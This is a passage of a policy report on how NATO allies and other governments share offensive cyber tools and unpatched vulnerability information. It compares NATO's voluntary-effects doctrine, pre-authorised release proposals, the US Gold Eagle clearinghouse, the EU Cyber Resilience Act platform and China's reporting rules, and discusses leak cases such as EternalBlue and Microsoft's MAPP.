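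Smeets's last reason is self-interest. A service that supplies a spying tool can more easily benefit from what the recipient collects with it. The recipient may not want to show an ally everything it steals, so before installing the tool, it should ask what the supplier will be able to see.

The number of people involved also affects how openly allies share. A Canadian official told parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that communication among allies is more open at the top-secret level because it is "simply a smaller environment to have to manage". High classification can therefore make sharing easier among the few people with clearance, while excluding everyone else.

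Jensen is more sceptical, writing that intelligence services keep their technical means secret from friends as well as enemies and rarely share much through bodies as large as NATO. Both accounts can be true if the sharing Smeets describes happens mostly between pairs of close partners. But Smeets's argument is about incentives, and nobody outside the agencies can count the exploits they have shared.

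Military commands can also help an ally by training its analysts to find flaws or by providing a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. American specialists have visited 16 consenting countries, including Ukraine between December 2021 and February 2022, to search local networks for intruders. A holder that will not release a flaw might use such a visit to look for signs of it on the ally's machines, which protects the ally without giving it the details.

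### NATO's voluntary effects

NATO doctrine allows members to provide the results of a cyber operation without sharing the means. Under Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA), a member offers to produce an effect, such as disabling a radar network. It keeps the exploit, tools and operators to itself and does not have to explain its method.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) requires this arrangement for every offensive cyber operation and for any action outside networks that NATO has authority to enter, even one with a defensive purpose. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing political body, must approve the operation or mission and must expressly approve any exception. The country that contributes the forces producing the effect keeps command of them. NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre, at its military headquarters in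 Belgium, advises commanders and coordinates the offers.

The Royal Danish Defence College's *Joint Doctrine for Military Cyberspace Operations* (2019) applies both NATO and Danish doctrine to Danish operations under NATO, with Danish doctrine prevailing where the two differ. Its annex on planning is restricted.

According to Jensen, NATO members coordinate less on offensive cyber than on nuclear weapons. Decisions on nuclear use are strictly national, but allies broadly know what the weapons do and how aircraft or missiles would deliver them, and they have had a common planning group since 1966. NATO staff may start planning an offensive cyber operation without knowing what any member can do.

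### A request from start to finish

Suppose the Council has approved an operation, and the commander wants to disable an enemy's air-defence network in one province for forty minutes while transport aircraft cross. The network depends on the faulty router. Ally A can exploit the flaw. Ally B found the same flaw independently and is using it to spy on the enemy's defence ministry. Neither ally knows that the other has found it. NATO leaves the details of requests and offers to a separate framework document, so the middle steps here are a plausible reconstruction.

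| Step | Commander and staff know | Ally A knows | Ally B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planners describe the effect they want | The need, place and time; no ally's capabilities | Its own flaw | Its own flaw |
| 2. Joint boards review the target and add it to the target list | The target and its legal assessment | The target, once the request arrives | The target, if its officers sit on the boards |
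| 3. Ally A reviews the request at home | That they are waiting | The tool, its chance of success and what use would cost | Nothing of A's review |
| 4. Ally A offers the effect | That A believes it can deliver | All of the above | At most, that an offer exists |
| 5. The commander accepts and fixes the time | The window and the fallback plan | Whether the flaw still works that morning | Perhaps the timing, if its aircraft are flying |
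| 6. Ally A's operators carry it out | Whether the radars appear to go quiet | What they did and what else they touched | That its own access has failed, if the enemy reacts |
| 7. Both sides assess the result | Whether the aircraft crossed safely | Whether the enemy has probably found the tool | Nothing about the cause, unless A explains |

In the fifth row, the commander has only A's word that the effect will work, and the enemy may have updated its routers overnight. With pilots' lives at stake, the commander may prefer to bomb the radars. Jensen expects allies to choose conventional weapons more often as the consequences of failure become more serious. A could help by estimating its confidence without revealing the tool, but a commander who cannot see the basis for "80 percent" cannot tell whether the estimate is careful or optimistic.

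Legal review has a similar gap. The contributing country must follow international law and its own national law, but allies interpret international law differently. Britain attached a reservation to the doctrine because it does not accept that a cyber operation can break a separate rule of sovereignty, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The contributing country's lawyers might approve an operation that another ally's lawyers would reject, and that ally would share the political blame without having seen the plan. ComplexDiscovery reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members have now stated how they think international law applies in cyberspace, alone or through an EU declaration. Planners can use these statements to check where two allies differ.

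Row seven matters most for vulnerability disclosure. If the enemy captures A's tool and adapts it, the tool may next hit B's hospitals, which use the same router. SCEPVA brings the effect into NATO's planning but leaves it to A to warn B.

### How many members take part

Jensen counted at least 16 of NATO's 30 members that had or wanted offensive cyber capabilities in 2022, and reported that at least nine had pledged to make theirs available for NATO operations. The figure of nine comes from a 2019 news report, and Smeets still used it in 2022.

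The alliance now has 32 members, but it does not appear to have published a newer total of pledges, so nine is best read as an old minimum. Later accounts also suggest that fewer states can deliver an effect on demand than want to. *Counterpunch: NATO must take the offensive*, published by CEPA, a think tank on European security, lists only a few members that conduct offensive operations through military cyber forces, including the United States, Britain and Canada. Most allies concentrate on defending networks. This is consistent with Jensen, who included states still trying to build a capability.

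NATO C2COE's *Shortread on Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies*, from the alliance's centre for the study of command and control, describes the arrangement as the current framework and defends it as a response to how states handle cyber capabilities rather than a design flaw. The 2020 doctrine is under review. In July 2026, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) condemned Russian cyber activities. According to Pink.rs' *Crvena linija za Moskvu*, a Serbian news report, the Council also announced that NATO had strengthened its framework for integrating cyber effects into "operations, missions and activities". The 2020 doctrine covers only operations and missions. Adding "activities" might allow allies to offer cyber effects in peacetime, but the reported sentence is too short to settle that.

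### Why members keep the means to themselves

Jensen's explanation starts with secrecy. An advanced cyber operation works only while the target is unaware of the weakness it exploits, whereas an air force can overcome defences by sending more aircraft. Ordinary intelligence is easier to share because the supplier can hide its source. For example, an ally can act on a report that an enemy ship will sail at midnight without knowing who intercepted the order. But to judge whether a cyber attack will work, or what else it might damage, the ally needs technical detail that exposes the flaw.

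Uncertainty, by contrast, gives allies good reasons to demand that detail. They want to know whether the operation will succeed, whether it is lawful and whether it could spread. Jensen's remaining three obstacles concern what happens after the flaw is used. An attack can end spying that relies on the same flaw, or use up a flaw that another ally was saving for a more important target. The enemy, or a criminal, can also rebuild the tool and turn it on allies, who would be safer if someone had told them what to fix.

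A member considering an operation has three choices. It can share the details with all the relevant allies, or at least with the most influential, which for most members means the United States. It can offer the operation's effect without sharing the details, which leaves its allies bearing the risk from whatever they haven't been told. Or it can act without telling anyone.

Some members have more freedom in these choices than others, although NATO's rules protect the secrets of large and small members alike. Jensen thinks the United States can expect forgiveness if it acts alone, while a small country such as Denmark would find it hard to refuse an American request for details.

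Jensen admits that he takes each obstacle to its theoretical extreme and that public evidence is thin. He expected a serious crisis to make members more open, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly tested this. American forces carried out offensive, defensive and information operations in response, but The National Interest reports that NATO's operations centre neither requested nor coordinated them. If allies did share more that year, they probably did so bilaterally.

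His most useful proposal is to separate tailored tools from mundane ones. Some military tools resemble commercial or criminal malware and reveal little about their owner, yet states tend to classify them as tightly as a flaw that took years to find. States could share the mundane tools widely and review the tailored ones case by case. NATO members already do something similar with defensive material, routinely exchanging threat information through the alliance.

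### The case for deciding each time

When a holder releases information case by case, it can withhold the second file if an ally mishandles the first, which limits the damage to one flaw. It can also share protective advice first, see how the ally uses it, and release the technical detail later. A shared collection gives the holder less control, because recipients may already have taken everything by the time one of them proves careless.

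Vulnerability information is also better suited to small groups. A zero-day against a single important target may be useful to two allies but dangerous if shared with thirty, and the more valuable the secret, the more risk each extra recipient adds. No general rule can identify those two allies in advance, because the choice depends on who runs the product, who is already spying on the target and whose police would see the file.

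The strongest argument for sharing case by case is that each ally can get information that suits its needs. Allies differ in skill and exposure, and Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* describes a range from major cyber powers to small states without well-developed capabilities. A country with a capable cyber agency can turn technical detail into a detection rule overnight, while a country without one may need a simple instruction to switch off remote management and a specialist to help. Someone who knows both countries can write a different message for each, and each message will do more good than a standard file.

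### How the faults show in practice

The most visible fault of case-by-case sharing is delay. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, doubts that members would have time to ask one another for voluntary release in a fast-moving war. Delay also affects peacetime warnings. An ally's liaison officer in Washington might read about a vulnerable router but be unable to send the page home, and the approved version might arrive only after the attack. The holder of the information can measure the delay by recording when the ally first asked for it and when the ally could first act on it. Agreeing on release conditions beforehand removes some of the delay.

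Duplicated work is less visible because each country sees only its own work. Ally A and Ally B may both have spent six months finding the router flaw. The holder's officials also repeat much the same review for each country that asks. The Canadian official, speaking to parliamentarians, mentioned no joint review in which allies discuss cyber incidents and learn from them, so allies may also repeat each other's mistakes. Typical signs of duplication are two allies reporting the same flaw to a vendor within weeks, or an ally requesting help with a problem that the holder solved last year.

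A collision usually shows up only as lost access. B's operators are cut off from the defence ministry and cannot tell whether the enemy found them, a technician replaced the router or A used the flaw. They may waste months investigating a leak that never happened. To avoid this, A and B must compare targets beforehand, which Jensen notes even American organisations have had trouble doing among themselves. Friction can also arise when an enemy uses servers in an allied country. In *NATO allies’ offensive cyber policy: a growing divide*, Smeets proposes a memorandum on when members may operate in each other's networks and how to weigh the interests at stake. A would learn from it whom to contact, but not who holds which flaw.

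Officials rely on personal trust where rules leave gaps. Where the default is NOFORN and agencies apply different standards, a release may depend on one official who knows the ally's liaison officer and is willing to argue for it. This can work very well until one of them changes jobs. Then the messages stop, or the new official discovers that the limits on information about a flaw were only agreed verbally. An agency can test how much it depends on personal ties by asking a newcomer to find, from the files alone, which allies know about a given flaw and what each promised.

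## Central stores and release agreed in advance

Allies can avoid some of the delay and duplicated work of case-by-case release by agreeing on the rules before a particular flaw comes up. They can build a central store of full details, or keep an index that shows only who knows about which flaws. They can also leave every file with its owner and promise one another what they will hand over on request.

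### Three designs and their rules

Each design must specify who may deposit, query and withdraw information, and who may veto its release. The table gives a workable default for each.

| Design | Deposit | Query | Withdraw | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full store | Any member; the law may also oblige companies to report | Members, across the whole collection or only in cases opened to them | The depositor can delete an entry, but not the copies others have made | The depositor, when it sets the terms of access; the operator can cut off a member that attackers have breached |
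| Index | The holder enters a product and a contact, with no technical detail | Members, who learn whom to ask | The holder, at any time | The holder, on each request |
| Pre-authorised release | Nobody; there is nothing to deposit into | The recipient asks the provider for something the agreement covers | The provider, by giving notice that it will narrow or end the agreement | The provider, mainly while negotiating; later only if the agreement reserves a right to refuse |

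A full store is the fastest option. If it contains the router file from the earlier example, an ally's analyst who notices odd traffic at two in the morning can look up the signs of intrusion without contacting anyone in another capital. The drawback is that the holder no longer knows why someone wants the file. The operator can log every search, but the log must then be kept secret too, because it shows which products each ally is worried about or perhaps planning to attack.

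An index would have helped the two allies who were unknowingly using the same router flaw, one to spy and the other to attack. Each could have seen that the other knew something about the product and called. But even an index entry reveals that a product has a flaw. Members could hide the entries and let each party ask only about a flaw it already has, with "match" or "no match" as the answer.

Members could compare hashes, which are codes computed from the entries with a one-way mathematical function, instead of descriptions. This protects the entries less than it seems to, because a member could hash every possible entry and see which codes appear in the index. If an entry consists of a product, a component and a type of flaw, then 5,000 products, 100 components and 50 types make 25 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash quickly. To prevent this, the operator would have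 to limit the number of queries or run the comparison itself.

Pre-authorised release leaves no collection to steal. It does depend on the provider being reachable and keeping its word on the day.

### A proposal for pre-authorised sharing

The most detailed proposal for release without a store concerns weapons. JAPCC's 2022 essay, by researchers and officers at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, names two obstacles in NATO's voluntary-effects arrangement. The first is delay, because requesting a capability and deciding whether to supply it would take days or even weeks. The second is that the provider must be willing when the request arrives, and a government under pressure has reason to doubt how an ally will handle an expensive tool.

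The essay recommends that pairs of friendly nations negotiate before any conflict what they will share. Its model is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, which grades assurance from 1 to 7 and under which countries agree to accept one another's evaluations. The essay would describe each cyber capability in three ways:

- Expected Cyber Effect (ECE) is what the user can assume the tool will achieve.
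- Potential Lateral Uncontrolled Movement (PLUM) is how far the tool could spread beyond its target, with the harm an enemy could do by capturing and reusing it.
- Target Class is the kind of system the tool works against, such as air defence.

The two scores are independent, so a tool that affects only low-priority targets may still spread widely. The provider would then want guarantees that the recipient can contain the tool.

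During the negotiation, the ally that wants help names a specific system, such as one model of air-defence missile. The provider answers only with the system's class, in this case "air defence". The ally learns that the provider has something relevant but not which flaw it uses, and the provider learns what it may have to deliver.

In the essay's example, state X agrees to give state Y air-defence tools up to ECE 5 and PLUM 3. X caps the spread at 3 because it is unsure that Y can keep the tools safe. Y is less generous with powerful tools but worries less about spread, so it offers X tools up to ECE 3 and PLUM 5. When war comes, Y asks for the strongest tool the agreement allows. X immediately delivers the best it has within the limits, a tool rated ECE 5 and PLUM 2.

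The comparison with the Common Criteria is weakest at grading, because that standard relies on independent inspection of products, whereas X would have to grade its own secret exploit. Y could not check the grade or know whether X had kept back a better tool. The scores also leave out whether anyone else depends on the flaw, so X might hand over a tool that meets every agreed limit and still end a third ally's spying that relied on the same flaw.

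Another problem is that X may want the tool for its own operation on the day Y asks for it, and the essay's example gives X no right to refuse. A broad right to refuse would make release voluntary again, which the scheme was meant to prevent. A narrow right, limited to operations already under way and with an hour to invoke it, would keep most of the speed.

Pre-authorisation seems better suited to defensive information, which remains useful after an ally has acted on it. Two governments could agree that if either sees a flaw being exploited anywhere, it will send the other the signs of intrusion within twelve hours, and the other may warn its infrastructure operators immediately. They would also need to settle originator control beforehand, because a standing promise is of little use if the information came from a third country whose permission is needed each time.

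### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws, many of them found with AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d), Gold Eagle's legal basis, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its tasks are to keep organisations from scanning for the same flaws, to discover and validate vulnerabilities, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

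The order creates no duty to report. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it uses the government's existing authorities and resources. One of these authorities, set out in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, is a statutory power to receive information about vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure. Companies take part voluntarily (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as a way to coordinate work, with no authority to order companies to fix flaws.

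CISA and the Treasury launched the software that handles the reports in August. It works together with VINCE, the platform that CISA uses for coordinated disclosure and that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built. From ExecutiveGov's account of the launch and CERT/CC's instructions for users, a report takes this route:

1. A finder submits a vulnerability that an AI system has helped to identify.
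2. Gold Eagle checks whether the report is valid and removes duplicates.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE.
4. The coordinators add the vendor and any other organisation they need. Each gets an email when they add it, as CERT Coordination Center's *Case Handling* explains, and an organisation that is in no cases sees an empty dashboard.
5. The vendor and the coordinators work on a remedy, and a public notice follows.

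Legal commentators differ on how reports reach Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that finders submit reports through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and that the reports then go to Gold Eagle for triage. A later briefing on Mondaq quotes CISA guidance that tells people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure and treats Gold Eagle as the channel for AI-enabled reports. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch VINCE's successor, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, and all reports to CISA must go through it after 17 November.

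A finder may worry that a report to the government will end up with the intelligence agencies. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* offers some assurance, because reports that CISA collects under it do not go through the equities process. But CISA wrote the policy before Gold Eagle existed, and section 2(d) lets the clearinghouse discover flaws as well as receive them. Flaws that government engineers find themselves are harder to distinguish from those the equities process was built to judge. The NSA's role as a consulted agency adds to the concern. The government could resolve it by publishing a one-sentence commitment that Gold Eagle will send every valid flaw to the vendor.

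### Doubts about Gold Eagle, and its record

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. At the launch in July, SC Media noted that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

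The government has since answered the last of these. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements VINCE and companies' existing vulnerability management, and replaces neither. The question of daily operations is only partly answered. The Mondaq briefing describes joint management by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, which leaves open whom a vendor should call when two of them disagree. Data security matters most of the three to anyone considering depositing an unpatched flaw, and none of the public descriptions explains how the data is protected.

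Officials justify the clearinghouse mainly as a way to prevent duplicated work. Gold reported that one official said it would stop people from scanning for and fixing the same vulnerabilities. Such duplication is plausible. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic gave selected firms early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws. It cites Anthropic's report that in the first month the partners found over 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, few of which anyone had disclosed by then. With several organisations running similar models over the same open-source code, many of the findings will be duplicates.

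It is less clear that large vendors need help with repairs. Mosk found that vendors took no longer to fix reported flaws after the launch, even though the firms with access, 13 of the largest American companies and organisations, more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms. But volunteers maintain much open-source software and may have neither the time nor the money to handle many reports, so Gold Eagle's value probably depends on whether its engineers write patches for them or only forward the reports.

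The White House stated in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures, and neither does the account of CISA's August launch. A useful first report would give four figures, none of which would help an attacker: the number of submissions, the share that were duplicates or invalid, the number of flaws patched and the median time from submission to patch.

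Participants' legal protection may also be less secure than they expect. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Companies should check the act's current status before relying on it. The Mondaq briefing suggests contract terms as a possible substitute.

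Neither the executive order nor the White House announcement mentions allies. An allied agency can still send a report, because VINCE accepts reports from anyone, and the coordinators could add the agency to a case. But the agency has no stated right to search the collection or to learn about a flaw before the public does. For now, allies benefit from Gold Eagle mainly through better patches. The US government could change this without building anything new, by adding the cyber agencies of a few close allies to cases that affect those allies' infrastructure.

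### The European Union's reporting platform

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU to report flaws that a malicious actor is already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They report through a single platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live. Manufacturers may also report flaws that nobody has exploited, but they do not have to.

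According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available or, for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

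Suppose the router's manufacturer is based in the Netherlands and sells in every member state, and attackers start using the flaw. The manufacturer reports to the Dutch computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, and ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The Dutch team must then pass it "without delay" to the teams in the other 26 countries. Each team also gives its national market surveillance authority the information it needs to enforce product rules. Information from one report can therefore reach more than fifty public bodies before a patch exists.

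The European Union's *Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), Article 16 of the act, requires ENISA and the national teams to set procedures for sharing details of unpatched flaws only with those who need to know. The team that first receives a report may delay passing it on, but it must immediately tell ENISA, give its reasons and indicate when it will send the report.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines when a team may delay because of what the report contains. The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictive markings such as TLP must be insufficient to manage it. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

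- The manufacturer expects to provide a remedy within 72 hours. If it misses that time, the team must send the report.
- The report contains enough to build an exploit, particularly one that unskilled attackers could use. The delay ends once a remedy is available.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect themselves and hold back the rest until there is a remedy.
- The team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure and the parties have not yet consented.

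The third condition is tiered release written into law. A careful team should probably consider it first, since the others can leave 26 countries with nothing to act on. The second condition has no fixed end date, so if a manufacturer never produces a patch, "strictly necessary" is the only limit on the delay. A jailbreak report would often meet the second condition from the start, so anyone designing a clearinghouse for AI developers will face the same problem.

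A team may also withhold a report from a particular country if attackers have breached that country's team, or if there is good reason to think that team cannot keep the information confidential. The regulation gives serious staff shortages and outdated software as examples of such reasons. Multinational schemes rarely let one member judge another's security. The excluded country can restore its access by showing that it has fixed the problem, but its citizens still have vulnerable routers in the meantime. If attackers compromise the platform itself, every team may stop using it until ENISA announces that it is safe again.

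ENISA can be denied the details too, but only if the manufacturer claims one of three grounds in its 72-hour notification: that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country where the manufacturer reported it, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what the product is, the general nature of the exploit and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. If it suspects a danger to the whole market, it can recommend, but not order, that the national team release the full report. A manufacturer, such as a router company, is also poorly placed to judge a state's essential interests and will probably ask its government what to write.

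Two other provisions make reporting easier to accept. Under Article 17 of the act, reporting does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability. ENISA adds a flaw to the public European vulnerability database only after a remedy is available and the manufacturer agrees. Article 17 also requires ENISA to produce a technical report on trends within 24 months of the start date, so the first is due by September 2028.

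Article 16 provides no way to share reports with allies outside the Union. Britain or the United States would have to rely on arrangements with a European team, subject to any markings on the report. The article also doesn't expressly forbid a national team from passing a report to its country's intelligence service, although the need-to-know procedures could forbid this.

### China's reporting rules

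Under Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its network product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, so the ministry collects vulnerabilities that attackers may not know about. Each report includes the flaw's technical features and the products it affects. The ministry shares the reports with the police and the national computer emergency team.

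The rules also prohibit giving an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds the router flaw may tell the Dutch manufacturer but not CISA, ENISA or CERT/CC. Publication normally has to wait until the maker offers a remedy. Mosk notes that researchers outside China can still publish flaws in Chinese products without the maker's cooperation, so the restriction mainly affects people subject to Chinese law.

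The Log4j case showed that the ministry was serious about being told early. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported that flaw, in a widely used piece of open-source software, to the foundation that maintains it. This met the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry as well.

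The evidence that Chinese intelligence uses these reports is substantial but indirect. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, traced how the ministry's reports circulate and concluded that they reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the growing use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. Microsoft's inference rests on timing, and the hackers may also have used more zero-days because they had become better at finding them. Neither source shows a company reporting a particular flaw and state hackers then using it. A vendor that files these reports should still assume that intelligence officers can read them, and should try to have a patch ready for customers within days.

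### NATO as an issuer of identifiers

NATO has no equivalent store, but in August 2026 the NATO Cyber Security Centre, part of the alliance's communications and information agency, gained the authority to assign CVE identifiers (NCIA, 2026). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a worldwide catalogue that numbers each publicly disclosed flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one. The centre works under ENISA, which oversees a group of issuers, and may number only eligible flaws within NATO's own organisation and systems.

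An identifier is an index entry for a flaw that is public or soon will be, so this doesn't give NATO a collection of its members' secrets. The centre will still gain experience in checking reports and matching duplicates, which an index of undisclosed flaws would also require.

### The schemes compared

The four settings of a tier (recipients, content, timing and permitted use) show how little these schemes have in common.

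| Scheme | Who receives | What | When | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAPCC's proposed agreements | One named ally | A working tool within agreed limits on effect, spread and target | On request, without delay | Use against the agreed class of target |
| Gold Eagle with VINCE | The vendor and others added to the case, then the public | A validated report; for the public, the flaw and a remedy | After checking; the public later | Repair and protection; no published terms for allies |
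| EU platform | A national team and ENISA, then teams wherever the product is on sale | A warning, a fuller notification and a final report | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a remedy; delays possible | Reducing risk, handling incidents and enforcing product rules |
| China's 2021 rules | The industry ministry, the police and the national emergency team; by outside accounts, intelligence as well | Technical detail of any known flaw in the product | Two days | Officially, managing and repairing flaws; no effective outside check |
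| NATO's CVE role | Everyone | An identifier for a disclosed flaw | On or around publication | Any |

The last column is the least developed. American and European rules specify in detail who gets a report and when, but contain much less on what a state recipient must not do with it. An ally that joins a store should ask for an explicit ban on offensive use, or an explicit list of exceptions, before it deposits anything.

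### The case for and against a store of unpatched flaws

The most obvious benefit of a central store is speed, and small countries gain the most from it. A state with six cyber specialists can read a shared file even if it cannot keep liaison officers in ten capitals. Access under standing rules also continues after an official with many personal contacts retires.

The operator of a central store can also see patterns that are not visible in separate files. If five governments have each reported one flaw in the same router, that suggests that the product needs a redesign and that the governments have been underestimating their combined risk. The operator could likewise check across an alliance for the aggregate risk that concerns IPCO in British decisions.

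The first argument against a central store is that its contents could be stolen. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a commentary from an unofficial guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, calls the EU's registry of unfixed weaknesses a powerful defensive tool and "an extraordinary target". A breach exposes every unpatched entry at once, and each new reader gives attackers another way in. The EU can suspend the platform after a breach, but this protects only reports not yet submitted. Intelligence agencies have lost control of tools that far fewer people could access, so designers of a store should assume that someone will eventually break into it.

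The damage from a theft depends heavily on what the store holds. The EU's rules require manufacturers to report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, so a thief would gain more flaws to use but few that were entirely new. Theft from a store built on the Chinese rule would expose flaws that no attacker had yet found. Gold Eagle is closer to the Chinese case, because AI systems find many flaws before anyone exploits them. The lack of a description of how it protects its data is therefore more serious than it would be for the EU platform.

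Members may also stop depositing their most valuable information. A government that expects 30 others to read what it deposits will contribute flaws it no longer needs and keep the rest for bilateral talks. The store can then become less useful even as the number of entries grows every month. Legal duties prevent this among manufacturers, but no state has accepted a duty to deposit the flaws its intelligence services hold.

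Mosk found more disclosure without more attacks, a result that supporters might cite. The share of participating firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4 percent before the launch, while the number exploited did not change. This is encouraging evidence for giving defenders good tools early. But the firms were searching their own code and open-source software. Mosk did not study governments pooling unpatched flaws, so his results can't settle whether a shared collection is worth its risks.

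An operator can reduce those risks without giving up the store. It can open each file only to the parties in that case, as VINCE does, and leave working exploits with the finder or the vendor unless a recipient has to reproduce the fault. Once a patch is widely installed, it can delete technical detail that nobody needs any more. Allies that want early warning of collisions can add a restricted index and leave the most sensitive flaws out of both the store and the index. Each precaution slows release somewhat, and an operator that adopts all of them will have a system close to case-by-case release, but with better software.

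## What each added recipient costs

Each party told about an unpatched flaw adds ways for the information to leak, including careless staff, contractors, laws that may compel disclosure, and enemies who target that party. Even if the original holder tells nobody, someone may steal the information or discover the flaw independently. The risk from adding a recipient is therefore the increase over the risk the holder already faces.

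### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind WannaCry, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to SC Magazine, the agency kept it secret for five years, although some staff thought the tool was so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) relays a Washington Post report that former employees and officials had worried about the exploit long before the leak.

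On 8 January 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of Windows exploits and listed what it had for sale. It published the files on 14 April, 96 days later according to emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017). Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch in March.

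On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files for ransom and spread itself using a modified EternalBlue. It infected more than 300,000 computers. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. Many victims had not installed the March patch, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

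No public evidence suggests that an ally leaked EternalBlue, so a flaw can leak even if its holder shares it with no one. The late warning to Microsoft protected everyone who installed the patch promptly. But the NSA did not tell the public how dangerous the flaw was, so computer owners had no special reason to hurry. An agency that decides to withhold a flaw should probably write the vendor report and the public warning that same day, since it may later need both at a few hours' notice.

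### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives many security companies details of flaws before it publishes the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly patches, according to Shiro Hardware's *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025). Members at higher levels of the program get the details sooner.

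The programme had a confirmed leak in 2012. Attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop function appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Microsoft investigated, concluded that the Chinese firewall maker Hangzhou DPTech Technologies had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled the company.

The 2025 case is much less certain. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. In July, attackers used SharePoint flaws to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft identified three groups based in China, two of them linked to the state. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites Bloomberg's report that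 the company was investigating whether MAPP had leaked.

Microsoft did not publicly name a leaker, and Beijing denied involvement. Windows Central wrote that Microsoft "evidently" found leakers, but the outlet inferred this from the company's later changes. The attackers could also have compared Microsoft's first, incomplete patch with the old version, heard about the flaws from someone who knew of the contest entry, or found them on their own.

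| Case | Established | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers published NSA code, and WannaCry used a modified version | Who the group was and how it got the files |
| MAPP, 2012 | By Microsoft's own finding, a member broke its agreement | How many people had the code before it appeared online |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Attackers exploited the flaws before patches fully worked | Whether any MAPP member leaked them |

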